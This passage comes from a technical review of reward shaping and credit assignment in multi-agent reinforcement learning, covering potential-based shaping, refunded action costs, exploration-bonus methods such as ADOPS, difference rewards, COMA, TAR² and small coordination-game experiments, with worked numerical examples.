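The equivalence also explains how a poor potential can slow learning. Matignon and colleagues showed that starting estimates that are too low can make an agent keep repeating the first action it tried. Wiewiora warns that when estimates are below their true values, the time to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A potential that is too low has the same effect, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged.

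Devlin and Kudenko showed that potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing an agent's initial Q-values, even when several Q-learners train together. Shaping one agent therefore affects its teammates in the same way as giving that agent different initial Q-values.

### An action cost with a refund

Designers can turn the cost per shot from the previous section into a potential. Let

Φ = −c × (number of shots fired so far)

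while the episode is running, and Φ = 0 when it ends. The state has to include the number of shots, since the potential depends on it. With no discounting, a shot changes the potential by −c, so it costs c. If a robot has fired n shots by the end, its potential jumps from −cn to 0 and it receives cn. It gets back everything it paid.

With a cost of 0.03 per shot, the plans compare as follows:

| | Chance of winning | Charges | Refund | Return with refund | Return without refund |
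|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, 12 shots | 0.90 | −0.36 | +0.36 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Plan B, 4 shots | 0.70 | −0.12 | +0.12 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Untrained team, 12 shots | 0.05 | −0.36 | +0.36 | 0.05 | −0.31 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the refund, plan B scores higher than plan A, and doing nothing scores higher than the untrained team can. Adding the refund ranks plans by their chance of winning, whatever the penalty per shot and whatever plans the team discovers. A plain action penalty can change the goal because it stays in the return and differs between plans.

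The refund also helps the five agents that must all advance. An agent that advances alone now gets 0 instead of −0.1. If each teammate advances half the time, the agent's expected reward for advancing is 0.0625 instead of −0.0375, so its best response is to advance.

The refund removes the reason to prefer inaction, but a new learner has to discover it, and it arrives as late as the reward for winning. Because shaping is equivalent to changing the starting guesses, the learner behaves like an unshaped one that starts with an estimate of 0 for states where it hasn't fired, −c after one shot and −2c after two. Its first shot therefore lowers its estimate for firing, while the estimate for waiting stays at 0. If it always picks the action with the highest estimate, it may stop firing and never find out that its estimate was too low. If it keeps exploring at random, it will gradually correct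 the estimates, but the team can spend a long time inactive first.

Designers can avoid this by reversing the sign. With Φ = +c × shots fired, a robot receives c for each shot and loses the total at the end. This gives untrained robots a reason to try firing without changing the ranking of the plans. Whether the extra shots lead to useful experience depends on the mission.

With discounting, the robot receives part of the refund before the last step. A robot that has fired n shots receives (1 − γ)cn on each later step before the last if it doesn't fire on that step, and cn on the last step if it doesn't fire then either. If designers instead give the whole refund as a single reward of cn at the end, the shaping rewards will not cancel exactly.

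A penalty on every time step needs a further penalty at the end of the episode to leave the solutions unchanged. Suppose γ = 0.9 and every state has a potential of 10 until the episode ends. The shaping reward is then 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 per step, the same as a plain penalty of 1, but on the last step it is 0 − 10 = −10. This final penalty equals the discounted sum of the penalties the agent would have received from that step on if the episode had never ended. A plain time penalty leaves it out, so a team can reduce its total penalty by losing quickly.

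### Potentials for actions

A potential over states can't directly tell an agent that one action is better than another. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan proposed potentials that depend on both the state and the action in 2003. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) gives the formula as

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the next action. The sum still cancels, but what remains is −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. The best Q-values in the shaped task are now Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so different actions in the same state can lose different amounts.

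Suppose robot A's partner always follows it. Going north is worth 0.9 and going south 0.6. The designers add a correct hint by giving north a potential of 0.5 and south 0. The robot then learns shaped values of 0.4 for north (0.9 − 0.5) and 0.6 for south. If it simply takes the action with the higher shaped value, it goes south, even though north is better and the hint favoured it.

The robot therefore has to add the potential back before it chooses, which restores 0.9 and 0.6. *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this step as recovering the original greedy policy from the shaped values. Because of this step, a designer can't add an action potential to the reward and leave the rest of the learning algorithm unchanged. Devlin and Kudenko expected the guarantee to extend to teams, but their 2011 proof covers only potentials over states.

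### Potentials that change during training

Designers often learn more about a mission while training is under way, and a learner's own estimates can also serve as a potential. The early proofs assumed that the potential of a state never changes. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, removed this assumption. At time t, their shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

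where t′ is the time at which the agent arrives in s′. The sum cancels as long as the agent uses the same potential when it arrives in a state and when it next leaves. The remainder is the starting potential, with a minus sign, so the policies of a single agent and the equilibria of a game stay the same.

Suppose a room's potential is 0.2 when a robot enters, and a training update raises it to 0.5 before the robot leaves. If the program uses the new value for the exit, the robot gains 0.2 on entering and loses 0.5 on leaving, ignoring discounting. The net reward of −0.3 is a penalty for visiting that room at that moment.

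This can easily happen in systems that store past experience and learn from it repeatedly. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards. If the program updates only the arrival potential and keeps the old departure potential, the rewards no longer cancel and the proof doesn't apply. If it recalculates both with the current potential, each version is a valid shaping reward, but the learner faces a slightly different problem after every update. The proofs don't establish how well it will handle those changes.

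Bahrpeyma also cautions that the guarantee is clearest when the potential depends only on the state and the time. If the potential depends on the learner's parameters, any proof has to treat those parameters as part of the state. Preserving the best policies in that enlarged problem does not necessarily preserve them in the original mission.

### Turning an arbitrary reward into a potential

Sometimes designers want to give a plain bonus but can't see how to express it as a potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning a suitable potential during training. Their method starts with a potential of zero for every state and action and adjusts it until the shaping reward matches the bonus. They claimed that starting at zero guaranteed the best policy would stay the same.

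Behboudian and colleagues disputed this in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), and Forbes and colleagues accept their finding that the method can change the best policy. The cancelling sum shows why starting at zero isn't enough. If the sum starts at any time t, the remainder is the potential at time t of the current state and action. This is zero for every action at the start of training, but it can differ between actions once the method has learned a potential.

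To match the bonus of 1 for entering by the south door, the method has to learn a potential of −1 for choosing that door and 0 for what follows. The robot then receives 0 − (−1) = 1 for going south, with no deduction later. This is the plain bonus that destroyed the better equilibrium. By the necessity result, no method can give an arbitrary fixed bonus in full and still be safe in every environment.

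Behboudian and colleagues proposed a different method called policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES). It multiplies the influence of the bonus by a weight that falls to zero before training ends, so the agent finishes by learning from the mission reward alone. This protects the mission objective only if the agent has enough time left to unlearn any bad habits.

### Refunding bonuses for exploration

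Recent work has focused on bonuses for reaching unfamiliar states. These bonuses depend on everything the agent has seen so far, so they can't be written as a simple potential over states. In 2024, Forbes and colleagues introduced potential-based intrinsic motivation, which lets the agent collect such bonuses during an episode and takes them all back on the last step. The total is therefore zero whatever the agent does, as with the refunded action cost.

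Discounting makes it difficult to cancel an early bonus at the end of an episode. If the agent receives a bonus of 1 at the first step, the penalty that cancels it after T steps is 1/γᵀ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is about 620 after 640 steps, the length of the longest episodes in which the method had sped up training, and about 10¹⁹ after 4,500 steps.

In 2025, Forbes and colleagues tried this method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very rare. Rewards of that enormous size did appear, and the agent fell into the inaction trap even though the proof was sound. It settled almost immediately on standing still and never scored a point. The team ran each of the two versions only once, but the size of the deductions leaves little doubt about the cause.

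A generalized version subtracts each bonus after a fixed number of steps instead of at the end. This keeps the deductions small but leaves little time for the bonus to have an effect. The best delay in a preliminary test was a single step, and even then the agents scored lower than those with an ordinary exploration bonus. PIES did well at first, but its scores fell as the weight on the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and they never recovered.

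Forbes and colleagues then developed action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping, or ADOPS, which changes a bonus only when it would alter the agent's preferences. The agent estimates its expected mission reward and expected bonuses separately. Suppose its current policy has an expected mission return of 0.7 from some state, a particular action would give 0.6, and there are no later bonuses. A bonus of 0.05 for that action would bring its total to 0.65, still below 0.7, so ADOPS leaves the bonus unchanged. A bonus of 0.3 would bring the total to 0.9, so ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 0.1. If an action is at least as good as the current policy on the mission reward, ADOPS raises its bonus where necessary so that the bonuses don't steer the agent away from it.

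This allows the total bonus to depend on what the agent does, which potential-based shaping over states rules out, but it requires different assumptions. The main proof uses exact values, which a real agent can only estimate. It also assumes that training never settles on a policy when changing a single action would be clearly better. Forbes and colleagues consider this last assumption reasonable for a competent learner, but their proof is for one agent. In a team, changes by the other agents can alter which action is better.

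All three versions of ADOPS beat PIES over 20 runs each. The version that phased in the correction gradually also beat the ordinary exploration bonus (p = 0.038). This is modest evidence, since the experiment compared several methods in a single game. Still, the result shows that a shaping reward can preserve the best policy without taking back all the reward it adds.

Bahrpeyma reviews another approach by Lidayan and colleagues (2025), who define the potential over the agent's whole history of experience. They prove that if this potential never falls during training and has an upper limit, its influence fades. For any tolerance, the policy's mission return eventually stays within that tolerance of the best possible return. For example, a potential could count the distinct rooms an agent has entered. Once the agent has entered them all, the count stops rising and exploring can't earn any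 more shaping reward. The guarantee applies only late in training, so the agent may pursue rooms instead of wins for a long time before then.

### What the proofs leave open

Shaping acts like a set of starting guesses, so it can affect which equilibrium a team reaches. Devlin and Kudenko cite Wellman and Hu's earlier finding that the joint policy agents learn is highly sensitive to their initial beliefs. In the two-door mission, a potential that favours the south door leaves the northern equilibrium intact but can still lead untrained robots south. Devlin and Kudenko observed this kind of effect in a small coordination game, where a poor potential led agents to a safe but inferior equilibrium.

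The proofs compare the returns of complete policies. They don't cover how much a team learns in the time available, and training may end long before the team finds the best policies. There is much less theory on when shaping speeds up learning. Bahrpeyma cites Laud and DeJong, who measured how many decisions separate an action from an informative reward. They showed that when this number is small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region instead of the whole environment. This helps explain why frequent feedback can be useful, but it doesn't tell designers whether a particular potential will help their team.

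A table stores a separate estimate for every state and action, so its estimates can shift to offset any potential exactly. In a neural network, adjusting one estimate changes others too. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows, in grid worlds and two standard control tasks, that even adding a constant to every potential can affect learning. With γ = 0.99, for example, progress from a potential of 50 to 50.4 earns 0.99 × 50.4 − 50 = −0.104, so the agent loses reward for moving in the right direction. If the designers subtract 100 from every potential, the same move earns 0.896, but a retreat from −50 to −50.4 also earns 0.104. These changes affect what an inexperienced agent tries next, though not which policy is best.

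Common adjustments to rewards can also stop shaping rewards from cancelling out. Suppose a robot is penalized 0.1 for each of 12 shots and should later get back 1.2. If the training program caps every reward at 1, the robot gets back only 1.0, leaving a net penalty of 0.2 for firing.

If the potential isn't zero at the end of an episode, the sum of the shaping rewards still contains γᵀΦ(s_T), which can depend on how and when the episode ended. Bahrpeyma credits Grześ with showing in 2017 that this can change what the agent learns. Suppose a win earns a reward of 1, the potential is the share of targets the team has destroyed, and the designers forget to reset it to zero at the end. With no discounting, an attack that wins 30% of the time and destroys 40% of the targets on average scores 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, while a cautious plan that never wins but destroys 80% scores 0.8. With the final potential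 set to zero, the attack scores 0.3 and the cautious plan scores 0. A fixed penalty c per action causes the same problem, because it amounts to a potential of −cn after n actions that the designers never reset.

Using the same non-zero potential for every ending avoids the problem only without discounting. With discounting, its effect depends on the episode's length, so the agent gains by ending the episode earlier or later than it should.

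The γ in the shaping reward has to match the one the agent uses for learning. If the shaping reward uses γ_F instead, every state after the start adds (γ_F − γ)Φ(s) to the agent's return, discounted according to when the agent gets there. For example, if the shaping reward omits the discount (γ_F = 1) while the agent learns with γ = 0.99, a state with a potential of 5 adds 0.05 for every step the agent spends there. Over an endless stay, the discounted total is 5, so an agent that would receive only 1 for winning does better by waiting.

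## Proofs and tests: rewarding each agent for its own contribution

Potential-based shaping doesn't change how much reward each agent receives for a win. A potential can indicate what an idle robot should do next, but once the shaping rewards cancel, that robot still receives as much for a win as the robots that did the work. The problem gets worse as the team grows. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, note that the contributions of hundreds of other agents can dwarf one agent's contribution to a shared reward.

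### The difference reward

Wolpert and Tumer proposed a remedy in the late 1990s, in papers that include *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*. They compare the team's result with the result it would have had without the agent:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

The difference reward for agent i is G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ), where z describes what all the agents do, G(z) is the team's result, and z₋ᵢ is the same situation with agent i absent or taking a default action. Wolpert and Tumer called their version the wonderful life utility, after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him.

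The difference reward is aligned with the team's result, and the proof takes one step. Suppose agent i changes its action and nobody else does, so that z becomes z′. The term G(z₋ᵢ) leaves out agent i's action, so it is the same before and after the change. Therefore

Dᵢ(z′) − Dᵢ(z) = G(z′) − G(z)

Any move that raises an agent's difference reward raises the team's result by the same amount. In a game with a single decision, each agent's best responses and the equilibria therefore stay the same. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general rule that designers can subtract anything from the team's result as long as it doesn't depend on the agent's own move.

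Devlin and colleagues tested difference rewards on a problem where some agents have to make a sacrifice. A hundred agents spread themselves over five sections of a beach. A section with x agents is worth x·e^(−x/7), which is highest with seven agents and falls almost to zero in a large crowd. The best arrangement puts seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth, which is then worth almost nothing, for a total of about 10.3.

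| What the agent receives | If it stays | If it moves |
|---|---|---|
| The value of its own section | 0.002 | 2.551 |
| The value of the whole beach | 10.303 | 10.280 |
| Its difference reward | −0.0003 | −0.024 |

An agent rewarded with the value of its own section will move, which spoils the arrangement. The whole-beach reward is higher if the agent stays, but only by 0.024 out of 10.3, and it also changes as the 99 other agents experiment with moves. The difference reward is higher by the same 0.024 if the agent stays, but it depends only on the section where the agent is, so moves elsewhere on the beach don't affect it. In the experiments, agents did badly with the section reward, significantly better with the whole-beach reward and better still with the difference reward.

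Agents can learn much faster with the wonderful life reward than with the team reward. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* describes a similar problem in which agents choose a night of the week to visit a bar that is best when moderately full. When only one night counted, agents with the team reward took 1,250 simulated weeks to settle on the best arrangement, about five times as long as agents with the wonderful life reward. When all nights counted equally, agents with the team reward took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the others.

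### Missions with more than one step

In a longer mission, an agent's early actions can affect what its teammates can do later, so G(z₋ᵢ) may depend on agent i.

Suppose robot B can search a building alone and succeed 90% of the time, and robot A's help raises this to 95%. Robot A could instead start by taking B's only key, after which the team succeeds 80% of the time with A and never without A. If the designers calculate the difference reward by removing A after its first move, helping earns 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 and taking the key earns 0.80 − 0 = 0.80. Robot A therefore learns to take the key, which makes it indispensable but lowers the team's success rate from 95% to 80%.

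The designers can avoid this by calculating the comparison as if A had been absent from the start of the mission. B would then have kept its key, so the comparison is 0.90 whether A helps or takes the key. Helping earns A 0.05 and taking the key earns it −0.10. In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2002), Wolpert and Tumer fix everything the agent can affect at a default value, including the later states of other agents. This restores the proof, but in a closely coordinated team one agent can affect almost everything, so the subtracted term removes very little of the noise from the other agents.

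Devlin and colleagues reach the same warning through the necessity result, which implies that difference rewards must change the equilibria in some missions.

### A mission that needs three agents at once

In one example, a team of five wins if at least three agents reach a site, and loses otherwise. If exactly three reach it, removing any one of them turns the win into a loss, so each gets a difference reward of 1. If all five reach it, the team would still win if any one were removed, so each gets 0. If only two reach it, the team loses with or without either of them, so they also get 0, the same reward as the three that never set out.

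Alignment therefore doesn't guarantee a usable signal. An agent learns something from going to the site only when exactly two of the other four also go. This happens in 37.5% of episodes if each of them goes half the time, but in only about 5% if each goes 10% of the time.

By the alignment proof, the average advantage of going over staying is the same with the team reward as with the difference reward, so the difference reward can only reduce the noise around that average. It cuts the variance of the comparison by almost half when the others go half the time, but by only 13% when they go 10% of the time, which is closer to how a beginner behaves. The large gains in the beach and bar problems came where the team's result changes a little with every agent's choice. Devlin and colleagues say that difference rewards work best when the original reward has such a gradient throughout, which a win-or-lose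 reward lacks.

Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *D++*, extended the difference reward to tasks that need several agents at once. Their method also considers what would happen if the team had more agents like this one. It adds n imaginary copies of agent i and divides the improvement by n:

Dᵢ⁺⁺(n) = [G(z with n copies of i added) − G(z)]/n

The method keeps the ordinary difference reward when it is at least as large as the reward from adding a full team's worth of copies. Otherwise, it adds copies one at a time until the reward rises. An agent alone at the site needs two copies to win, so it gets 1/2. If two agents are there, one copy is enough, so each gets 1.

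| Agents at the site | Team's result | Difference reward for each agent there | D++ for each agent there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first agent to arrive now has a reason to wait for the others. However, the imaginary copies go wherever the agent goes, so the added term depends on its action and the alignment proof no longer applies. Suppose there are four agents and two sites, and the team wins if three agents meet at either one. If two agents stand at each site, the team loses, but every agent gets a D++ reward of 1. An agent that crosses to the other site would complete a group of three and raise the team reward from 0 to 1, but its own D++ reward would stay at 1, so D++ has turned a losing arrangement into an equilibrium.

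Copies also don't help much when the site needs three different kinds of robot, since three identical ones wouldn't complete the task. Designers can change the difficulty of the task instead of the reward. Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer, in *Curriculum Learning for Tightly Coupled Multiagent Systems*, gradually increased the size of the environment and the number of agents a subtask required, and found that this made rewards less scarce. In the example, one agent at the site would be enough at first, then two, then three. The team finishes training on the real mission, so no hint remains in the reward at the end.

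### Counterfactual baselines in deep learning

The difference reward requires the designers to know what the team would have scored without the agent. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA, in which a neural network learns to make this comparison. The network, called a critic, estimates the team's return Q(s, a) for any joint action a. COMA then credits agent i with

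Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) Q(s, a₋ᵢ, a′)

The sum runs over every action a′ that agent i could have taken, each weighted by its probability πᵢ(a′) under the agent's policy, while the other agents' actions stay fixed. The subtracted term is the counterfactual baseline.

In the two-door mission, suppose B goes north and A picks a door by coin toss. A's going north is worth 0.9 and its going south is worth 0, so the baseline is 0.45. COMA credits A with 0.45 for going north and −0.45 for going south. A difference reward that compares the result with and without A gives A less information here, because the team loses without A and the difference reward therefore equals the team reward, 0.9 or 0.

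Wolpert, Tumer and their colleagues had already used this kind of comparison outside deep learning. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls it the aristocrat utility and describes it as the difference between an agent's actual action and its average action. According to the paper, it is easier to learn from than the wonderful life utility but harder to calculate.

A baseline of this kind can't change the direction of learning on average. COMA trains its agents by policy gradient, which adjusts the policy to make an action more likely in proportion to its credit. For a baseline b that doesn't depend on the chosen action, the average contribution to the adjustment is

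b Σ πᵢ(a)∇log πᵢ(a) = b∇ Σ πᵢ(a) = b∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline only reduces noise, provided that the critic's estimates are accurate. If the critic has never seen a win, it has no basis for telling one action from another, so COMA doesn't solve the problem of the first success.

### Combining difference rewards with potentials

Potentials can guide agents before they first succeed, and difference rewards can separate one agent's contribution from another's. Devlin and colleagues combined them in two ways.

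The first method, counterfactual as potential (CaP), keeps the team reward and uses G(s₋ᵢ), the team's result without agent i, as agent i's potential. An agent then gets extra reward for moving into a state where the others are doing well. The method preserves the equilibria of the original game, and designers don't have to invent a potential. But in a win-or-lose mission, this potential is as sparse as the reward. In the three-of-five example, it stays at 0 until three of the other agents reach the site.

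The other method is difference rewards incorporating potential-based reward shaping (DRiP). It adds an ordinary potential to the difference reward:

Dᵢ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential preserves the equilibria of the game that the difference rewards define. If those rewards changed the equilibria of the original game, the potential doesn't restore them.

Devlin and colleagues ran each method 30 times. In the beach problem, DRiP converged 23.8 times faster than difference rewards alone. However, the potential it used assigned each agent to a particular section by its number and sent the surplus agents to one crowded section, which came close to giving them the answer. With a potential that attracted agents to any slightly overcrowded section, DRiP's final performance was lower, about equal to that of the team reward with its best potential. CaP did better than the plain team reward. Compared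 with the team reward plus the strong handmade potential, CaP did worse when the agents made one move but better when they made five.

In another test, four agents spread out over a grid to observe four points of interest, and the team scored only the best observation of each point. The potential rewarded moving away from the centre, where the agents started. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, DRiP's final score was 196% higher than the score from difference rewards alone. That baseline was low, as difference rewards did worse there than rewarding each agent for whatever it observed itself. One likely reason is that an agent gets no difference reward for finding a point that a teammate already observes better, so it misses some of the practice it needs.

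Devlin and colleagues recommend CaP when designers need the guarantee about equilibria and DRiP when they care more about performance. For a win-or-lose mission, DRiP with a well-chosen potential looks more useful, because CaP gives little guidance until the team is close to winning. The experiments didn't test this, because rewards changed gradually in both tasks.

### Sharing out the final reward over time and agents

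Even a perfect difference reward may arrive only at the end of the mission, so the agent must still learn which of its 300 actions mattered. Reward redistribution tries to assign credit across both time and agents. A neural network trained on finished episodes estimates which moments and which agents mattered, then divides the final reward accordingly. *Agent-Time Attention for Sparse Rewards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (She, Gupta and Kochenderfer, 2022) proposes one such network. *Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022) proposes another, called AREL, and reports higher win rates in simulated StarCraft battles than three earlier redistribution methods.

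Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built on AREL with a method called TAR². If the team's final reward is R, agent i receives

rᵢ,ₜ = wₜ · uᵢ,ₜ · R

at step t. The weights wₜ divide the reward over time and add up to 1 over the episode. The weights uᵢ,ₜ divide each step's portion among the agents and add up to 1 at every step. If the team wins, the network gives 30% of the credit to the moment when the robots found the door, and robot A did half the work at that moment, A receives 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for it. If the team loses and R is 0, every agent receives 0 at every step, so TAR² can't help a team that has never won.

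Kapoor and colleagues claim that TAR² is equivalent to potential-based shaping and therefore preserves the best policies. They assume that there is no discounting, that the final reward can be divided into contributions from each agent at each step, and that the last observations and actions are enough to predict that reward. They define agent i's potential at step t as the final reward times the share of the credit that the agent has received so far. The change in this potential between steps equals the redistributed reward, which looks like the form used in potential-based shaping.

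However, the earlier proofs also require the potential to depend only on the state and time, and to be zero at the end of the episode. The TAR² potential depends on how the episode will turn out, so the same doorway has a positive potential if the team goes on to win and zero potential if it loses. At the end, the potential equals the agent's total share of R, so the sum leaves a remainder that depends on what the agent did.

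This remainder would be harmless if the shares were fixed, for example at a fifth of R for each of five agents, but a learned share can vary with the agent's behaviour. Suppose a robot can guard the door, which gives the team a 90% chance of winning, or rush in, which gives it 80%. The network gives the robot 10% of the credit for a win if it guards the door and 40% if it rushes in.

| What the robot receives | Guarding | Rushing in |
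|---|---|---|
| Team reward only | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Its share only | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Team reward plus its share, as in the proof | 0.99 | 1.12 |

The robot does better by rushing in, whether it receives the share alone or on top of the team reward. Kapoor and colleagues also claim that each agent's policy moves in the same direction with redistributed rewards as with the team reward. They reason that redistribution multiplies each episode's reward by the agent's share in that episode, which is never negative. But giving some wins more weight than others can reverse the direction, as it does for the robot at the door.

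*Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later version of the TAR² work, claims that the guarantee holds however inaccurate the network is, because the method forces all the shares to add up to R. That would be enough if one learner controlled the whole team and maximised the total. But when each agent learns from its own share, it can gain by increasing that share at the team's expense. In the bar experiments, a reward that split the team's result into shares adding up to the whole performed worse than both the team reward and the wonderful life reward.

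TAR² still performed well in tests. In three football tasks and three battles in SMACLite, a lightweight version of the StarCraft benchmark, it learned faster than the other redistribution methods and reached higher rewards. In the football tasks, it matched or beat handwritten rewards for every step. When the researchers removed the rule that shares must add up to the final reward, learning became unstable. In the 2024 test, a battle of five marines against six, TAR² beat every alternative except the game's own step-by-step reward.

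These results don't test the disputed guarantee, however, because both papers report rewards instead of win rates. In the marine battle, the reward includes points for damage, kills and defeating the enemy, so a team could improve its score without winning more often. The later paper uses rewards because they register partial success. This makes them useful for following progress, but they don't show whether a team gained credit at the expense of wins.

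Other recent work treats the two credit problems separately. *Towards Efficient Multi-Agent and Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a master's thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, proposes one method for collaboration between agents and another for decisions over time. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) redistributes reward only over time, to train conversational agents. It meets the condition that TAR² misses by setting the potential to zero at both the start and the end of a conversation. Each turn earns the change in potential, and the last turn earns the final reward minus the credit already given.

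Suppose the potential rises to 0.2 after one turn and 0.6 after the next, and the conversation ends on the third. If the conversation succeeds, the turns get rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which add up to 1. If it fails, they get 0.2, 0.4 and −0.6, which add up to 0. Unlike with TAR², the agent gets feedback on its early turns even when the conversation fails.

A team could use the same scheme with a separate potential for each agent. Every agent's total would then equal the team's result, which restores the guarantee but rewards the idle robot in full again. To avoid that, designers could replace the team's result with the agent's difference reward, which amounts to DRiP. They would then need a reliable estimate of how the whole mission would have gone without that agent.

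## Controlled experiments in small games with known solutions

In a game with two agents and six states, a researcher can list every equilibrium by hand. If shaped agents then settle on a worse outcome than unshaped ones, the researcher can check the list to see whether shaping created that outcome or only led the agents to an equilibrium that already existed. In a large mission, nobody can tell which of these caused a drop in the win rate.

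### A coordination game with a safe way out

Devlin and Kudenko accompanied their 2011 proof with an experiment on a game adapted from Boutilier. Each episode has three moves. On the first, agent 1 alone decides whether the pair plays safe or takes a risk. Playing safe earns the pair a reward of +9. If agent 1 takes the risk, each agent picks action a or b, and the pair gets +10 if their actions match and −10 if they differ. The third move takes them back to the start.

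Matching on a and matching on b are both equilibria. Clashing isn't, because agent 1 would do better by playing safe. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how often the agents match. If they match with probability q, the risk is worth

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

which is above 9 only when q is above 0.95. Playing safe is therefore an equilibrium too, as long as agent 2 would pick each action at least 5% of the time. Two untrained agents match half the time, so for them the risk is worth 0 and the safe route looks far better.

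Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of independent Q-learners without discounting for 100,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 100 times. One group had no shaping. A second had a good potential function, with values of 5 at the start, 10 after taking the risk, 15 after matching and 0 elsewhere. A third had a bad potential function, which assigned the 15 to clashing instead of matching.

| Group | How often it reached the best equilibrium | Learning time |
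|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 72% | Settled after 29,000 episodes |
| Good potential | 100% | Passed the unshaped group's final score within 2,000 episodes |
| Bad potential | 0% | Settled on the safe route after 10,000 episodes |

All three groups ended at equilibria of the original game, as the proof requires. But if only +10 counts as a win, the bad potential cut the win rate from 72% to zero. Shaping can therefore preserve the set of equilibria and still make the mission result much worse. The loss in payoff was small only because this game pays 9 for playing safe.

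Learning also stabilized about three times as fast in the group with the bad potential as in the unshaped group, so designers who judged the shaping by that speed would have counted it a success.

The bad potential probably did harm by shrinking the gap between the rewards for matching and clashing on the second move. Without shaping, a match earns 10 and a clash −10, a gap of 20. The good potential widens this gap to 35, since a match earns 10 + 5 and a clash −10 − 10. The bad potential narrows it to 5, since a match earns 10 − 10 and a clash −10 + 5. The third move makes up the difference, but the agents have to learn that first. Until they match reliably, agent 1 has good reason to play safe.

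### Bonuses that did change the goal

A fourth group received plain bonuses of 5 for entering the start state, 10 for taking the risk and 30 for clashing. These agents learned to clash, which no other group did. The totals for one episode explain why:

| Outcome | Payoff in the game | Bad potential's rewards, move by move | Total with bad potential | Plain bonuses | Total with plain bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
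| Match | 10 | 5 − 10 + 5 = 0 | 10 | 5 + 10 = 15 | 25 |
| Clash | −10 | 5 + 5 − 10 = 0 | −10 | 5 + 10 + 30 = 45 | 35 |
| Play safe | 9 | −5 + 0 + 5 = 0 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The potential-based rewards cancel over the three moves, so the totals are the original payoffs. The plain bonuses remain in the totals and make clashing the best outcome. Matching is no longer an equilibrium, because either agent can raise its total from 25 to 35 by switching actions.

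However, the comparison changes both the type of shaping and its size. The plain bonus for clashing was 30, while the bad potential there was only 15. With a plain bonus of 15, clashing would total 20, while matching would still total 25 and playing safe 14. Matching would remain the best outcome, and playing safe would no longer be an equilibrium, because any result of taking the risk would beat it. In this game, a modest plain bonus for the wrong outcome could have served the team better than a potential built from the same numbers. But designers would have to work out the payoffs first to know this, and they usually lack that knowledge.

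### The same potentials with different settings

Devlin reran the game in 2013 with a safe payoff of 5 instead of 9. Taking the risk is now the better choice when the agents match more than 75% of the time, which should make the best outcome easier to reach. But training lasted only 500 episodes, with a high learning rate (α = 0.5) and random exploration that began at 30% and shrank by 1% per episode. Pairs trained without shaping found the best equilibrium less than 10% of the time.

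The good potential helped, but the bad one, with the same values as in 2011, helped even more. Devlin's explanation is that the bad potential drew the agents into taking the risk, which gave them more chances to match by luck. That explains why it beat no shaping, but not why it beat the good potential, which rewards taking the risk by exactly the same amount. The bad potential may have helped more because the immediate penalty for an early clash was only 5, compared with 20 under the good potential, so the agents were less easily deterred. The experiment didn't separate these explanations. The payoff, training length and exploration schedule also differed between the studies, so it is unclear which change reversed the ranking.

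Devlin also tried potentials that changed at random throughout training, with values between 0 and 50. These carried no information about the game, yet agents trained with them found the best equilibrium more often than unshaped agents. An improvement over no shaping is therefore weak evidence that the designers' hint was correct, since it may come from agents trying more varied actions. A potential that favoured the safe route led every pair to play safe. None of the groups in the rerun learned to clash.

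The effect of shaping also depends on the learning algorithm. Devlin put two agents in a small grid, each with its own goal, and used a potential that rose as an agent got closer to its goal. Shaping made independent Q-learners learn faster but did not change their final performance. Q-learners that valued every combination of the two agents' actions failed to learn a suitable policy at the standard settings without shaping, but quickly learned a good one with it. Distributed Q-learning never converged without shaping, despite extensive tuning.

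### Learning to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma

In the coordination game, both agents want the same outcome. In *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008) studied a game in which each agent is tempted to exploit the other. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The players remember only the previous round, so the game has four states.

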